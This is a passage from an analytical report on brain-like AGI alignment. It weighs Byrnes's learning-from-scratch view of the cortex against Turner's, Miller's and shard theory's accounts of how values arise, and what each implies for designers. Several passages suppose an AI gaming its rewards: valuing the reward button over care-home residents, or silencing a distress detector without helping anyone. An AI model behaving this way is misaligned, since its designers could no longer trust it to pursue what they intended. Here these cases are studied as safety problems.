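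Byrnes concedes that language models can fail in this way too. A coding model asked to remove a file's memory leaks might sometimes delete all the code, which satisfies the wording of the request but defeats its purpose. Such a failure would show that imitation doesn't guarantee common sense, but not how a brain-like AGI would behave.

### If nobody builds a brain-like AGI

Brain-like AGI may never be built, in which case this argument would not apply to any real system. Byrnes disagrees with people who say the brain is so complicated that copying it will take centuries. He argues that engineers would need to copy only the learning algorithm, which is much simpler than what it learns, just as the method for training a neural network is simpler than the trained network. He thinks the algorithm has to be fairly simple because it can rely only on very general regularities, such as that things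 are made of other things. Otherwise it is hard to see how the brain could have invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything our ancestors encountered. Some of the brain's complexity may also be unnecessary, since people without a cerebellum have lived independently and held jobs. Even so, he says that understanding the relevant parts of the brain well enough could take five years or a hundred.

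Engineers will more likely reach AGI some other way. Marblestone concedes that if large enough language models suffice for AGI, Byrnes's picture of the brain is of little use for AI safety. That seems right for Thought Assessors and the two design routes. The difficulty with rewards is more general, because Byrnes applies it to reinforcement learning agents of any kind, and a machine can learn to want the button whether or not its designers borrowed anything from the cortex.

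## How innate cortical structure would change the outlook for control of values

Byrnes's argument about rewards assumes a machine that starts with no concepts, as he thinks the cortex does. But genes divide the cortex into broad regions, spontaneous activity appears to train some of its maps before birth, and nobody has ruled out innate knowledge in the higher areas. Three hypotheses remain possible, each of which would give the designers of a brain-like AGI a different amount of control over its values.

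A *generic learner* is a cortex whose parts start out alike and differ only in the signals they receive. A *structured learner* also starts without useful knowledge, but genes give its parts different settings and long-range wiring, and the nervous system supplies some early training data. A cortex with *innate content* has knowledge in its connections before it learns anything. Generic and structured learners both fit Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch, and his view is closest to the structured learner.

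The table applies each hypothesis to a machine built on the same plan. The entries for the generic learner mostly follow Byrnes, and the others are this report's own inferences.

| | Specifying values | Checking them | Keeping them stable | Human-like values without copying human biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic learner | Designers can use only rewards, inputs and training experience. No concept has a location until it forms. | Designers have to search the whole network for each concept, and search again in every copy trained from different weights. | The reward function can stay fixed, but concepts shift as the machine learns. | Possible if designers supply rewards that do the work of human drives. Copying the cortex alone brings no values. |
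| Structured learner | Designers can also decide which region learns about what, and connect a reward to that region. | Designers know which region to search, but not which units. | A region keeps its subject while its inputs stay the same. Concepts inside it still shift. | Possible, but designers may also need the human settings and something like the training data before birth. |
| Innate content | Designers can connect a reward to a concept before training, if they can write the concept as connections. | Designers can test the concept before the machine learns anything. | Depends on whether learning can overwrite the concept. | Harder, because designers have to copy or reinvent the content as well as the drives. |

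A learner with innate structure can develop typical human concerns even if nothing in it encodes them. Fear of snakes and spiders may be an example. According to a comment under Byrnes's post *Heritability*, researchers once thought people might be born with this fear, but later work suggested they are born with a tendency to pay attention to such animals. Someone who keeps noticing spiders has more chances to learn to fear them. A machine built to attend to people's faces would likewise have more chances to learn what upsets them, though this wouldn't necessarily give it a reason to care.

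### Regions as addresses

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that evolution faced the same problem as AI designers, and could not attach drives directly to learned concepts. On his account, genes can't build a circuit that detects the thought of death and produces fear, or one that detects thoughts about cheating on a partner, sunk costs or other people's status. But genes can attach reactions to raw sensory signals, because those arrive at fixed places. For example, a circuit connected to the retina could detect cute faces and trigger a reward.

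Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: evolution found a solution to the problem that AI designers could use, evolution found a solution that they can't use, or genes can't directly detect most of the thoughts that matter to human values. He favours the last. He put the chance that genes do have access to several such thoughts at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

However, cortical areas do form in predictable places, so genes can specify a region, though not a single neuron. Picking one of 180 areas takes 7.5 bits, compared with 34 for a single neuron, and leaves about 90 million neurons to choose from. Byrnes concedes that genes may be more precise than this in a comment on *The heritability of human values*, a 2022 essay by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. He thinks that most people's concept of death lies in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to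 the millimetre, but not in the same neurons. If the cortex has a surface area of about 2,000 square centimetres, each square millimetre still covers about 80,000 neurons.

Some drives could work with such an address. Suppose a face region has 1,000 units. Each face activates a different set of 100 units, and a house activates 10. A fixed circuit that adds up the region's activity gets 100 for any face and 10 for the house, regardless of which units represent which face. It could reward an infant for looking at faces. But its total is 100 for both a friend and an enemy, so it can't reward loyalty. Rewarding loyalty would require a predictor that learns which units matter, like Byrnes's Thought Assessors. The address would still help the predictor, because connecting it to only one region would leave fewer irrelevant signals for it to mistake for the right one.

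A designer could fix addresses too, by giving a network separate regions with different inputs. This report's inference is that doing so might remove some of the ambiguity in the care-home example, where the training data fit both a machine that valued the residents and one that valued the button. Suppose one region receives only signals about people, another receives signals about objects, and the value function connects only to the people region. If only the object region represents the button, the value function can't use it, and only a weight of 1 on the residents' well-being predicts the rewards.

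But the nurse's reach for the button is also a human action, so the people region could still learn to represent the press. It might also respond to photographs of smiling residents. Innate structure can fix where a concept forms without determining what the concept includes. Designers, unlike genes, can train a chosen unit on labelled examples of distress, so they would know exactly where the concept is. But the machine would then care about whatever that unit responds to, and Goodhart's law would apply again.

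### The face region as a test

Face perception is the best example of a cortical function with a predictable location. *Social Origins of Cortical Face Areas* (Powell, Kosakowski and Saxe, 2018) describes the regions that adult primates use to perceive faces as highly stereotyped. A drive could connect to these regions however they arise, as long as they appear where its connections lead.

Turner had already considered the possibility that concepts settle into similar relative positions in everyone, so that genes could connect a circuit to wherever the concept of a person usually forms. He objected that people born blind develop dramatically different functional areas, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place in their brains, yet they care about others. The evidence on faces counts against this objection. The blind adults who felt 3D-printed faces had face responses in the usual place,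 so a circuit connected there would have received signals about faces in both blind and sighted people.

The macaques that grew up without seeing faces, by contrast, had no face regions, so a drive connected to the usual place would have received signals about something else. In the study by Labonte and colleagues, the arrangement of areas also differed between sleeping newborns, so a fixed connection might partly miss its target even in a typical brain. Connecting a drive to a fixed location works only if ordinary experience puts the expected content there.

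Faces are also far simpler than most of Turner's examples, and a region that responds to faces doesn't represent whether somebody is cheating. The face evidence therefore weakens his claim for broad categories that people recognise through the senses, but not for most of his list. Evolution may not have needed a fixed location in the cortex even for faces. According to Asterisk, the superior colliculus detects faces before the cortex has learned what they look like. Byrnes proposes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the Steering Subsystem combines innate detectors for faces, voices and gait into a general signal for thinking of another person, and that learned predictors link this signal to concepts. If he is right, learning connects the drive to the concept wherever the concept is in the cortex.

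### Shard theory and the heritability of values

Turner's argument supports *shard theory*, an account of human values that he developed with Quintin Pope. They claim that the genome specifies crude reward circuits rather than a large, intricate set of values, and that these circuits train the brain, which learns many heuristics that become active in particular situations. Someone who has often enjoyed a grandmother's company, for instance, might learn a heuristic that favours visiting her whenever she comes to mind. The theory's first assumption is that most brain circuits learn from scratch, starting from connections that are random at a local scale.

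Miller argues against that assumption in *The heritability of human values*, using evidence on *heritability*, the share of the variation in a trait across a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, which covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 0.49. Growing up in the same family typically had negligible effects. The main personality traits, which Miller treats as differences in what people find rewarding, have a heritability of about 0.4, and he says political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too. He thinks a few simple rewards that everyone shares can't explain these differences.

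But a heritable value need not be present from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* separates innateness from heritability for this reason. In *Heritability*, Byrnes points out that genes give people two arms, yet the number of arms has low heritability because the few differences come mostly from accidents. Divorce is heritable, although it depends heavily on cultural norms about marriage. The size of the genetic effect is also less certain than Miller's figures suggest. Twin studies put heritability at around 50%, but estimates from measured genes can be 5% or less. For personality, Byrnes attributes most of the gap to genes that act in combination, which the gene-based methods miss.

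Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that values learned from scratch *should* be heritable. People have different innate reward functions, partly because of their genes, and over the years they settle into the ways of living that suit those functions best. A toy model, which is this report's own, illustrates the point. Suppose that genes determine how rewarding a person finds solitude, $r$, and that upbringing gives the child a learned liking for it, $f$. Each later experience of solitude moves the liking a tenth of the way towards $r$. After $n$ experiences it is

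$$v = (1-k)\,r + k f, \qquad k = 0.9^n.$$

If $r$ and $f$ vary equally and independently across the population, the heritability of the liking is

$$h^2 = \frac{(1-k)^2}{(1-k)^2 + k^2}.$$

This is about 5% after two experiences, 54% after seven and 98% after twenty. Real values would be less heritable because chance also makes people differ. The model does not require innate knowledge in the cortex.

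Miller objects that heritability often rises with age, whereas he thinks shard theory implies that it should fall. The model can explain such a rise through continued learning from heritable rewards. But heritability doesn't rise for values in general. Miller's clearest example is intelligence, which isn't a value and whose heritability is about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. For personality, he cites an analysis in which heritability fell slightly. Byrnes can also explain values that appear late, such as those connected with sex, because he thinks the reward function itself changes at puberty.

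Byrnes also explains why parents might have so little lasting influence. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded as each one occurs, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Praise for obedience comes a few times a day, sometimes after the wrong behaviour, and the child may not like it. People keep learning as adults, as changes in public opinion on gay marriage show, although some things, such as a childhood accent, tend to stick. If an AGI also kept learning, a careful upbringing would not preserve its values when its reward function favoured something else.

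Genes can influence a person's values without acting through the reward function. A commenter under the same post gives the example of someone whose genes make them small and weak. Aggressive people are more dangerous to them, so they may learn to be more anxious.

### What depends on the cortex

Miller also argues that Turner misunderstands evolution. Genes can build a spine without scanning a finished one, because variants that build slightly better spines spread. By Turner's reasoning, Miller says, hearts and retinas couldn't evolve either. Pope replied under *The heritability of human values* that the argument is about how an innate circuit can locate a concept within a world-model that the brain has learned. The comparison with the spine fails there because the spine's basic layout doesn't depend on what the animal later learns. But Miller would be right about any concept that genes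 build into the cortex, since the same developmental programme could connect it to a drive. This part of the dispute therefore depends on evidence about the cortex.

Miller cites brain-imaging studies in which genes mattered more than shared family environment for the connections among 39 cortical regions, and in which patterns of myelin, the insulation around axons, were heritable throughout the neocortex. Byrnes replied that shard theory calls the connections random only *locally*, and that the large-scale wiring can be entirely innate. The imaging studies therefore count against a purely generic learner but can't distinguish a structured learner from a cortex with innate content. Even the evidence against a generic learner is imperfect, since people with similar drives seek out similar experiences, which may also shape their brains.

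The table separates the premises that the cortical evidence could overturn from the others. The assessments are this report's.

| Premise | Does it depend on how the cortex starts? |
|---|---|
| Genes can't pick out in advance the neurons that will represent a concept learned from experience | No. It applies to any such concept, whatever else is innate. |
| Nearly all human values rest on learned concepts | Yes. Innate concepts of kin or of cheating would be exceptions. |
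| Simple innate rewards, together with learning, are enough to produce human values | Yes. Innate cortical content might supply part of them. |
| Many human values are heritable | No. Differences in rewards, in cortical content or in the body could all make them heritable. |
| Natural selection shaped what people value | No. Selection could act on drives, on learning or on innate concepts. |
| Adults keep adjusting their values to their own rewards | No. The evidence for it comes from behaviour. |

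Turner similarly says in a footnote that values can be inaccessible to the genome even if the cortex doesn't learn from scratch. For example, a cortex born with a template for faces would still have to learn what a pension is.

Miller's case for evolved values survives too, because genes can influence a value without specifying the concept. In the comments under his essay, he cites an argument by Cosmides and Tooby that the genome leaves out whatever a child's surroundings will reliably supply. For example, genes need not encode much about space, time and causality if every child will meet objects that obey the same principles. Miller worries that calling the result "learned" discourages people from asking what it evolved to do. This report's inference for AGI is that a value that depends on what all human childhoods have in common may not develop in a machine with a different kind of childhood,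 even if its rewards are exactly right.

A commenter on Turner's post thinks it underestimates evolution in another way. Brains had circuits for controlling behaviour long before they had a cortex, and newer areas learn partly by predicting signals from the body that those circuits track. The thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon therefore triggers fear without any innate label for it. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to *abstract* concepts. Thought Assessors would be a mechanism of this kind. They would work with a cortex that starts out empty, so finding them would support the commenter's view without supporting innate content in the cortex.

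### Whether innate content would help designers

If researchers found innate content in the human cortex that bears on values, such as a rough concept of a person in distress, designers could give a machine a similar concept. They could connect a reward to it on the first day, long before the machine could plan around its designers. They could also test the concept on thousands of examples, and every copy of the machine would store it in the same units. Good starting connections might also steer learning away from bizarre solutions, as they did in the running task of Shuvaev and colleagues.

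The same discovery would make it harder to reproduce human values by copying human drives. In his comment on Miller's essay, Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. The social-instinct route depends on that difference, because designers would copy the reward circuitry and let learning produce the rest. If evolution built part of the basis for human values into the cortex, a team that copied only the hypothalamus and brainstem would leave something out without knowing what it was. The machine might enjoy company and laugh at jokes but lack some concern that almost everyone develops, and its designers might find out only after it had become capable.

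Copying the cortical wiring as well would not be an easy remedy, because designers would have to work out what each circuit represents, and some circuits might encode jealousy or hostility to strangers.

Designers who wrote the innate content themselves would know what they meant by it, but a built-in distress detector would respond only to the signs they thought of. If the machine can't revise the detector, it may learn to stop the detector from triggering without helping anyone. If it can, its concept of distress may drift away from the one the designers tested.

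Starting with concepts is an advantage even if the human cortex has no innate ones. Developers already train language models on text before reinforcement learning begins, and by then the network has some representation of kindness and distress that researchers can look for. But the extra difficulty of copying human drives exists only if the human cortex contains innate content that matters to values.

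*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns without rewards and largely through language, and that low-level rewards help tie these concepts to behaviour. The post describes itself as speculative and probably wrong in many details. If its main idea is right, a machine could learn much of the content of human values from text, without human drives, but it would still need something to make it act on them. Reinforcement learning could do this, but it can also change the concepts. Researchers who had found the units that represent distress before this training would have to check that those units still represented it afterwards.
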